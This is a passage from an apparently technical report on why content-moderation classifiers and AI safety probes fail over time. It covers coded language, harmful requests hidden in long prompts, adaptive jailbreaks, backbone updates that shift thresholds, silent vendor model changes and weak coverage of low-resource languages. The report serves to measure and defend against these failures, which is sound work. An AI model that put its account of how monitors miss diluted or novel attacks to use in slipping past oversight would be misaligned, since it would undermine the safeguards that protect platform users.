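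Time alone may do little to a classifier's performance on ordinary comments. Xin and colleagues set a toxicity classifier's threshold on earlier comments, aiming to miss at most 15% of the toxic ones, and it missed 15.5% of those from 2017. Larger gaps in time seem to matter more. *ParsHate* (2026) reports that a Persian hate speech model scored above 88 out of 100 on posts from 2020 to 2022, close in time to its training data, but between the mid-50s and mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015. That test used posts older than the training data, whereas a platform needs to know how its classifier will perform on future posts. Still, *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful terms spanning more than a century, says earlier studies consistently found sharp drops on data from distant periods.

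Many of these studies report F1, which is hard to interpret because it depends on prevalence as well as error rates. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most became worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. In their main example, mT0-large, the F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. But a fall in the share of hateful posts in the sample may explain this. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, presumably because it labelled everything harmless. If so, its scores on harmless posts depend only on prevalence and imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. That change would have lowered mT0-large's F1 to 0.38 even if its error rates had stayed the same.

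Their second experiment is better evidence because it holds the meaning of each sentence constant. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined synonym. Six of the 20 models then classified more than a tenth of the sentences differently. Models that ranked highly on fixed hate speech benchmarks did not reliably rank highly in either experiment, so a good benchmark score would be weak evidence that a classifier can handle future vocabulary.

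Malware detection has a longer record of this kind of testing, and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows how an overall score can hide a decline. A detector trained on three months of data kept an AUROC of at least 0.9986 in every later month of a 14-month dataset. Over that time, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this unfamiliar malware, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of familiar malware. The threshold was set to produce 0.1% wrong flags but produced 0.62% in one month. A sixfold increase on the threats platform would mean about 600,000 wrong flags a day. *DRIFT* (2026) found that three detectors of malware-generated web addresses also missed sharply more as time since training increased.

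A classifier can lose more performance when it is moved to a different policy than when it is left in service for years. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested guard models, which classify chatbot prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, against the gaming platform Roblox's detailed list of harms. Some had an F1 below 30%, and the models that struggled included ones that did well on general safety benchmarks. A likely reason, given in *RSafe* (2025), is that developers train such models on a fixed list of categories, and the models often fail to recognise harm outside it.

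### Coded language

Some new vocabulary exists because of moderation. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right accounts on TikTok that use coded terms to avoid moderation and to mark who belongs to the group. Such terms also spread beyond small communities. ISD's *Lexical laundering* (2026) traces antisemitic slang from the forum 4chan into mainstream feeds, where it keeps its original meaning.

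People with nothing hateful to say also alter words to avoid moderation. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined captions in more than 200,000 Chinese film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels and found that around 80% of creators altered words. They changed terms for violence and crime, as well as superlatives such as "most", which Chinese advertising law restricts. Zhao chose a genre in which the practice was likely to be common, so 80% is probably too high for social media in general. Zhao thinks creators respond to what they believe the platform removes, whether or not it does. A classifier that treated every altered word as suspicious would therefore flag many harmless posts.

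It is harder to show that coded language keeps posts online. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed 65 TikTok posts that disguised hate as an ambiguous meme, and 49 were still online about four months later. But posts with openly hateful text disappeared at a comparable rate, so the disguise may not explain why those 49 stayed up.

Studies of classifiers often leave this problem out. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, only 30.4% of which fully addressed implicit hate, the category that includes coded terms.

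### Longer prompts

Covariate shift can also come from a new product feature. AI companies have made their chatbots accept much longer prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how longer prompts affect probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code. A harmful request is still harmful in a long prompt, so the correct label does not change.

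A probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and must combine these scores into one score for the prompt. The method of combining them made a very large difference.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
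| Highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with training on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In a simple average, 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 make up about 0.01% of the score. Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but longer prompts contain more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts worked slightly better on long attacks but cost 22 times as much.

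These rates depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose mainly to avoid flagging ordinary traffic. Even so, a test on short prompts would have put the weighted-average probe's miss rate at 10%, while the probe was missing nearly 90% of long attacks. A performance standard for such a probe should therefore state the maximum prompt length to which its limits apply.

### Why adversaries differ from wear

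A classifier's past misses are a less reliable guide to its future ones than a valve's failure records are, because people learn from each removal which wording to avoid. Corrosion is no more likely to start in a valve because an inspector missed it, so engineers can use the failure records of many similar valves to estimate how often the next one will fail, provided that the operating conditions are similar.

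The miss rate is the sum of q(x) × m(x) over all texts, where q(x) is the share of threats that use the text x, and m(x) is 1 if the classifier misses that text and 0 if it catches it. A test on last month's threats estimates this sum for last month's q. Users cannot change m, but they can change q by switching to texts that the classifier misses. If they reword one threat in five so that it always gets through and leave the rest as they were, the miss rate rises from 10% to 28%, and the platform misses 2,800 threats a day instead of 1,000. Running the old test again would still give 10%. If they reworded every threat this way, the miss rate would be 100%, so a good result on ordinary traffic does not limit how high the miss rate can go.

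Classifiers can miss far more attacks when the attacks are unfamiliar. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector caught 99.8% of the jailbreaks in their main test at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that it had not seen, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that succeeded in producing harmful answers. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe for further work that averages over ten tokens. It missed 2.4% of attacks built from known jailbreaks but 42% of attacks newly written by another AI model. They state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

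Xin and colleagues found a smaller gap for hate speech. Their second classifier, which also had a target of at most 15% misses, missed 29% of the hateful examples in a dataset built to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The dataset also differed from the training data in other ways. Updating the model on 800 chosen examples reduced misses to 15%. However, the reported accuracy implies that the share of harmless examples wrongly flagged rose from roughly 63% to 71%, which is too high for the updated model to be useful on a real platform.

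Roblox (2025) reports the same behaviour in service, with users continually finding new ways past its filter for personal information in chat. To find training examples, the company looks at users whose messages were blocked at first but later got through, because the later messages are more likely to contain wording that the filter missed. The filter catches 98% of such conversations in an internal test, but the company also has people and AI models attack new versions, partly because good versions become hard to tell apart on a fixed test.

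The miss rate does not necessarily jump as soon as someone finds wording that the classifier misses. Many people who post threats are probably too angry to experiment with wording. Piet and colleagues found that jailbreaks from 2023 changed slowly enough for weekly retraining to keep up, but they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. That assumption is unrealistic on a platform where users can see that their posts have disappeared.

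## What happens when the model or service underneath is updated?

A classifier can lose performance even if people's posts stay the same, because an update to the underlying model can change the score a post receives.

A probe is the clearest example of why a backbone update can make a classifier less reliable. The probe scores a post by multiplying each of the backbone's activations by a weight and adding up the results. It learned those weights from one version of the backbone, and a new version may represent the same post with different activations. Unless someone retrains the probe, it applies the old weights to the new activations. Threats may then no longer score reliably above harmless posts. Even if they do, all the scores may have shifted, leaving the old threshold in the wrong place.

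### A shift that AUROC does not detect

Suppose the threats classifier is a probe whose raw scores can take any value. The scores of harmless posts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of threats follow a similar curve with a mean of 3.61. A threshold of 2.33 gives the healthy operating point of 1% wrong flags and 10% misses. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by the same amount and nobody changes the threshold.

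| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 1.1% | 39% |
| Harmless posts flagged per day | 99,900 | 923,000 | 4,400 |
| Threats missed per day | 1,000 | 110 | 3,900 |

AUROC stays the same because the ranking does.

After the rise, the probe misses fewer threats, but it sends about 933,000 posts a day to a review team that can handle only 130,000. If reviewers took posts at random, they would reach about 1,400 of the 9,900 threats in the queue. The fall is at least easy to notice, because the total number of flags drops from 108,900 to about 10,500.

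### How often do updates damage the ranking?

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), then froze the probes and scored the same test prompts again after each of up to 12 kinds of update. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Testing six layers per model and five versions of each probe produced 2,520 usable combinations, or cells.

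Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less computing power to run. The others fine-tuned it, training it further on new examples. Duan used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to it, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
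|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast makes sense, because quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and fine-tuning is meant to change it. The percentages are less precise than they look, because the three fine-tuning rows come from about eight training runs, which Duan measured with many overlapping probes.

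How much an update harms a probe also depends heavily on what the probe looks for. Across all updates, big drops affected 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. The personal-information probes were the weakest before the updates, and some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the model handles such information. Duan tested no probe for threats of violence, and these results vary too widely to support a guess about how one would perform.

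The updated models still had most of the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained probes on the new activations in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### How often does the threshold fail?

Duan did not report the error rates at the threshold in use, which an owner needs to know. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with another public version. They tested 16 updates, two of them with two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 cells.

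The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells, fell by at least half in one and changed less than that in the other seven. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean 1.5 million wrong flags a day on the threats platform. AUROC changed by only 0.0058 in that case and by no more in any other. All 18 probes still met Duan's criteria.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
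|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-following | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-following, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

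The last row is the most worrying for a safety barrier. A seemingly routine update to the next version halved the share of harmful prompts caught, while AUROC barely changed. This is a single case, and Shire and Kim rightly decline to generalise from it.

Ten failures out of 18 in one direction probably overstates the risk to a typical platform. Eight of them came from a first group of nine cells, in which the probe was trained on a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Most of those updates turned the base model into one that follows instructions. A company that runs a probe on a chatbot is more likely to move between two instruction-following versions. Most updates in the second group were of that kind or were later training steps, and three of nine failed. However, the groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the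 gap. The second group's results also changed when Shire and Kim had the probe read only the last position of each prompt instead of averaging over the user's words. No update then doubled the false-positive rate, but two that had not halved it before now did.

Training a model to be safer can shift its probes' false-positive rates more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. The general training typically put the false-positive rate off target by a factor of about 1.5, averaged across layers. The factor was roughly 5 to 10 with the cleaner of two safety datasets. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as "harmful", though this is only suggestive because there was one training run for each dataset.

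### Why does random noise look so much worse?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure. They trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, from two Qwen models. They then added artificial noise to the embeddings of the test comments, rather than updating the models. When the noise reached roughly 0.02 to 0.03, AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. They describe noise of 0.02 as changing an embedding's direction by about 1°.

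That description doesn't fit their main experiment. Each embedding has a length of 1 and, for the smaller model, 896 coordinates. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate adds up to a length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in that many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31°. A turn of about 1° needs noise with a total length of 0.02. Sahoo and colleagues run one version of the experiment this way, pushing every embedding the same distance in one fixed direction. But this should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged, as in the example above. They report a collapse in this version too at the largest noise level, which is hard to reconcile with their equations.

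These results conflict with the other studies mostly because independent noise changes the ranking of comments, raising one score while lowering another, whereas real updates seem to move scores largely together. Shire and Kim adjusted only the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' old scores to match the new ones. This alone reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cells. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently from their noise, and they list the size of drift in production as an open question.

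Their experiment gives a reason not to rely on a classifier's own confidence to detect a drop in accuracy. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy dropped to 52% on a test set that was half toxic.

### Checking a probe after an update

The simplest check is to keep the harmless posts that set the threshold, score them again with the new model and count how many reach it. Nobody has to label anything new. If the threshold sits near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, though, the count depends on very few posts. Shire and Kim therefore also tried an estimate that uses all the scores:

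estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] ÷ [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are their values after it. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For the rise of 1 in the earlier example, the estimate is 9.2% ÷ 1%, or about 9. The check raises an alarm if the estimate is 2 or more, or 0.5 or less.

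They tested it on 156 cells from the first group of updates, this time across many layers. About two thirds of these cells were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had risen or fallen by at least a factor of two.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for a fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
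| Direct count of harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count did about as well as the formula, so a platform could reasonably use whichever its engineers find easier to explain. The general test, a standard drift detector, raised a false alarm for nearly half of the undamaged cells.

All of these figures concern false positives. An update that lowered only the scores of threats would pass a check on harmless posts, however many threats it let through. The owner should therefore also rescore a stored set of labelled threats. Old threats suit this check because only the model has changed, though they are a poor guide to how the classifier will handle next year's slang.

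### Moving the threshold or realigning the activations

If the scores have shifted, the owner can reset the threshold so that it again flags 1% of the stored harmless posts. In the uniform example, raising it from 2.33 to 3.33 restores the old operating point exactly. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells of the first group.

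The new threshold did not always restore detection. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table above, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second set of prompts, the share fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cells, it stayed close to its old level or rose. The nine cells do not include the one in which detection had halved, so they don't show how well the repair works where a platform would need it most.

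The stored posts must also resemble the ones the platform now receives. Skipping them and choosing the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before can fail if the share of harmful traffic changes during the update. When Shire and Kim tried this with traffic in which harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the probes caught only 20% to 32% of the harmful prompts, because keeping the flagged share constant meant raising the threshold. The same could happen to a platform that updated its model in the week of a riot.

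Duan proposes a different repair, called realignment. The owner runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 cells, realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information, for instance, returned to about 0.86, their level before the updates.

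Shire and Kim kept the old threshold and tested realignment with two kinds of map on 27 updates and fine-tuned models. With one kind, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the other, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, it was off by that much in 13 cases.

These results are compatible, since Duan measured the ranking and Shire and Kim measured the error rate at a fixed threshold. Realignment is useful when AUROC has fallen, and AUROC had hardly fallen in Shire and Kim's cells. After realigning, the owner still has to reset the threshold and then measure the miss rate. The threshold is part of the barrier, so changing it should require the same approval as any other modification.

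### Vendors that change the model without notice

A platform that runs its own probe usually knows when the backbone model changes. A customer of a vendor's moderation service may not, because the customer sees only scores and the vendor can replace the model behind them at any time.

Changes in the performance of commercial machine learning services have been common for years. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same test data to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022, for tasks such as speech recognition and judging whether a review is positive. Performance changed in more than 60% of 63 pairings of a service with a dataset. Individual answers often changed more than overall accuracy did. On recordings of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in a year, but about 21% of its answers were different. Microsoft's confidence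 scores on the same recordings rose by about 32 points while its accuracy fell slightly. A customer who passed low-confidence answers to a person for review would have sent far fewer of them, even though the service had not become more accurate.

The best-documented case in moderation is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, threats and other attributes. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 text prompts in February 2023 that other researchers had scored with the service by September 2020. The number above the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Threat scores changed the most, by at least 0.19 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly twice the average change for toxicity. The new scores may well have been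 more accurate, but a platform that had kept its threshold would have begun to flag a very different set of posts.

Researchers who used the service to compare language models had the same trouble. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in a well-known benchmark, one model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although the model itself had not changed. Jigsaw ran a mailing group to announce updates but warned that it could not cover every one.

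*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It reports that Jigsaw kept no public log of model changes and gave users no way to stay on a particular version. It also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that the published documentation left out. A long post with a threat at the end would therefore have received a valid-looking score that did not take the threat into account.

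### Detecting a silent update

Researchers have found cheap ways to detect when a vendor changes a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some services return these probabilities along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares their averages over two consecutive 24-hour periods. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

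Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not answer. The changes are therefore unconfirmed, and some may have involved only new hardware or software. Another limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, return probabilities.

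Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that limitation. They look for prompts at which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely, so the reply varies between repeated requests. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the reply is always the same. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirms one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

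A moderation service that returns numerical scores is easier to monitor for changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks regularly rescore a fixed control set of texts. A platform could do this daily with a few hundred posts, a tiny addition to its ten million. The set should include harmless posts and threats that score close to the threshold, since their classifications change first, and some very long posts, which could reveal a new length limit.

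An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but the change may not have made the classifier worse. Shire and Kim ran one model with identical weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations differed at 16 of 17 layers, yet the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value. After an alarm, it makes sense to test the service on labelled posts before changing the threshold.

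### Pinned versions and withdrawn services

Many vendors of language models offer version pinning, which lets customers keep using a named version until they choose to switch. This seems to help, since the hourly tracking found no changes in any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a GPT-4o version with its release date in its name. But the model that Together AI redirected also had a version number in its name, v0.3, and customers who missed the log entry would have kept receiving answers, but from its replacement. For a safety classifier, an error message would be better than a substitute model, because the draft performance standard already requires the platform to withhold posts that have no score.

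Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, because slurs and coded language change. A platform that pins one version for years avoids sudden shifts in its scores, but its classifier falls behind its users' vocabulary. The platform needs advance notice from the vendor and a period in which both versions run, so that it can score the same posts with each and set a new threshold before it switches.

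A pinned version stops working when the provider shuts down the service. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its customers included the *New York Times*. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool.

A customer can't carry the old threshold over to a replacement. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 from another vendor may mean something different. The customer can find an equivalent threshold by scoring a large sample of its own posts with both services, but only while Perspective still runs. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 research datasets. These scores will let researchers keep studying the old model, but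 they will be less useful to a platform whose users write about other things.

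## How uneven is performance across languages?

The classifier in the running example misses 10% of threats, but that figure is an average over every language on the platform. Suppose 95% of threats are in languages it handles well, and it misses 7% of those threats. The other 5% are in one language it handles badly, and it misses 67% of those.

| | Threats per day | Miss rate | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
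| Languages it handles well | 9,500 | 7% | 665 |
| Language it handles badly | 500 | 67% | 335 |
| All languages | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

The average miss rate is still 10%, but a third of the missed threats are now in a language that accounts for a twentieth of all threats. A random test of 1,000 threats would include only about 50 in that language. The draft standard allows up to 112 misses, so the classifier would pass about nine times in ten. Even if it caught nothing in that language, its overall miss rate would rise only to 11.65%, and it would still pass about one time in three.

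The draft standard's separate limits avoid this problem only for English, Spanish and Arabic. These limits require a fixed number of test threats per language (stratified sampling).

### Why classifiers do worse in some languages

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, but most languages are "low-resource", meaning they have few such examples. Developers often rely on transfer between languages. A multilingual model tends to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, so a classifier trained on English threats can recognise some Swahili ones. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model intended to cover 100 languages after training on translated examples in only 13. But transfer works only if the underlying model has learned enough of the language.

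Tokenization can also put a language at a disadvantage. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary of sequences that were common in its training data. A common English word is usually one token. A Burmese letter takes up three bytes in the standard encoding, and a tokenizer trained on little Burmese may fall back on single bytes, splitting a short word into a dozen or more tokens. Each of these tokens means little by itself, and a long post may exceed the classifier's token limit. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, suggest that a 512-token limit may be one reason why an existing detector of chatbot refusals found few refusals in most of the African languages they tested. The detector also had no specific training in those languages.

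A platform can translate posts into English before classifying them, but a bad translation can make it miss a threat. Slang and veiled threats are easy to translate too literally. For some languages, machine translation barely works. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put chatbot conversations into 11 African languages and scored the translations automatically. Translations into Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, averaged less than 1 out of 100, and the researchers dropped the language from the test.

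Many people also write one language in several ways, such as typing Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters or switching to English mid-sentence. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested language models on romanised mixtures of English with four Indian languages, and most scored below 50% at detecting harm. *BanglaShield* (2026) points out that multilingual safety studies have compared languages but not the written forms of a single language. It also cites research in which jailbreaks in romanised or mixed text succeeded less often than others, at least when the chatbot had to answer in a fixed format. That lower success rate doesn't help a social media platform, because a person who receives a romanised threat can still read it.

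Finally, some harmful posts make sense only to people who know the local culture. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) contains safe and harmful prompts about local topics, written by native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries, each in English and in a local language. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, missed about 68% of the harmful prompts from Thailand in English and 64% in Thai, so translating them into English would not have helped. The Thai writers may have written subtler prompts, since the same model missed only 25% of the harmful English prompts from Myanmar. (These miss rates are calculated from the study's F1 scores and false-positive rates, given that half the prompts are harmful.)

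### How large are the gaps?

Guard models trained on many languages have much smaller gaps between languages than those trained mainly on English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts in 28 languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Japanese | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
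| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict setting | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 91.3 | 83.9 |

WildGuard was trained in English. Its F1 score in Arabic was 17, which means it missed about nine in ten toxic prompts if nearly all its flags were correct. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and its score was only six points lower in Arabic than in English. Llama Guard 3 is the most consistent of the four but scores poorly in every language, so a performance standard needs to limit both the miss rate and the gap between languages.

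Training a separate model for each language seems to work too. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.86 on user prompts in English and ten South Asian languages. But a platform that does this has to test and maintain each of the eleven models as a separate barrier.

The Southeast Asian results are more useful for a performance standard because they allow a comparison of miss rates. Each cell in the table shows the miss rate on the English prompts, followed by the rate on the same prompts in the local language.

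| Model | Burmese | Tamil | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 48% → 100% | 51% → 98% | 64% → 77% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 17% → 89% | 26% → 81% | 23% → 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25% → 52% | 39% → 44% | 39% → 39% |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | 6% → 4% | 10% → 10% | 13% → 7% |

OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the roughly 210 harmful prompts in Burmese, but about half of them in English. A customer would still have received valid-looking scores. Gemma-SEA-LION, a general language model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, missed very few of the harmful Burmese prompts, but it wrongly flagged 15.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.8% of their English versions. Those extra false flags would create more work for reviewers and wrongly block users.

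Some of these misses result from the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, measures how well a classifier's scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Random scores would get about 50 out of 100 on these balanced sets. OpenAI's service scored 80 in Tamil, so a lower threshold would probably catch many of the Tamil prompts it missed. It scored 60 in Burmese, where a lower threshold would help much less. A single threshold for all languages is hard to justify, but a platform needs labelled examples in each language to choose separate ones.

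Guard models also perform poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues tested models in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa and Wolof, with about 1,000 prompts per language. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less. Guessing would have scored around 50%, since about half of the prompts were safe. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag safe ones. Commercial general-purpose models did much better, and an open model adapted to African languages averaged 90.6%.

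Abdullahi and colleagues tested how well 15 models judge whether a chatbot's replies break a written policy, using 2,307 items in ten African languages. When the policy and conversations were both in English, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion parameters) had an F1 score of 95. Its score fell to 81 when the conversations were in an African language, and to 52 when the policy was too. The 20-billion-parameter version's score fell from 97 to 85 and then to 78 under the same conditions. A platform that uses either model should probably keep its policy in English, whatever language its users write in.

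With both the conversation and the policy translated, a selection of the models decided wrongly in 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. These figures combine misses and wrong flags. The Nyanja test had only 39 items, so any one model's figure for that language could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Do translated tests give the wrong answer?

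Many multilingual tests consist of machine-translated English prompts. One objection is that this produces stilted text that nobody would write. *SEA-Guard* (2026) adds that machine translation is poor for many Southeast Asian languages and that translated data often leave out culturally sensitive topics.

The best comparison comes from Tasawong and colleagues, who tested both translated prompts and prompts written by native speakers. The translated prompts came from English benchmarks, and annotators corrected the machine translations. The average ranking score was 5.7 points lower in the local languages than in English on these prompts, and 6.1 points lower on the prompts native speakers wrote. Testing with translated prompts therefore still revealed the language gap, at least when fluent speakers corrected the translations.

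A third section of the test covered local taboos, and scores there were about 36 points lower than on the general prompts, in both English and the local languages. Much of this drop comes from prompts the annotators could not agree on, such as ones critical of Thailand's royal family. The researchers labelled these "sensitive" and counted them as safe. Llama Guard 3 scored 57 on the English versions with the sensitive prompts and 90 without them, compared with 94 on general prompts. Leaving them out also raises the share of harmful prompts, which by itself raises this kind of score. A better classifier can't settle such cases until the platform's policy team decides what it wants removed.

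*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by having AI models write prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, based on local rules for AI. PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 was 0.89 on PolyGuard's own test, which is largely machine-translated, but 0.71 on BabelSafe's simple prompts and 0.34 on its harder ones. Translation may explain only a small part of the drop, because BabelSafe also uses different rules, contains deliberately disguised requests and includes English.

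Translated tests also have a less obvious bias in which items are kept. Abdullahi and colleagues kept an item only if its translation scored above 70 out of 100, which left 98 of 388 items in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. These are the items that a machine could translate well, and they may also be easier for a model to understand.

High scores on the English versions also don't show that a platform should translate posts into English before classifying them. Azime and colleagues started with English prompts and translated them into African languages, so their English results are for the original text. A platform would have to machine-translate in the other direction, such as from a user's Hausa into English, and neither African study measured how much is lost in that step.

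### Studies of moderation in practice

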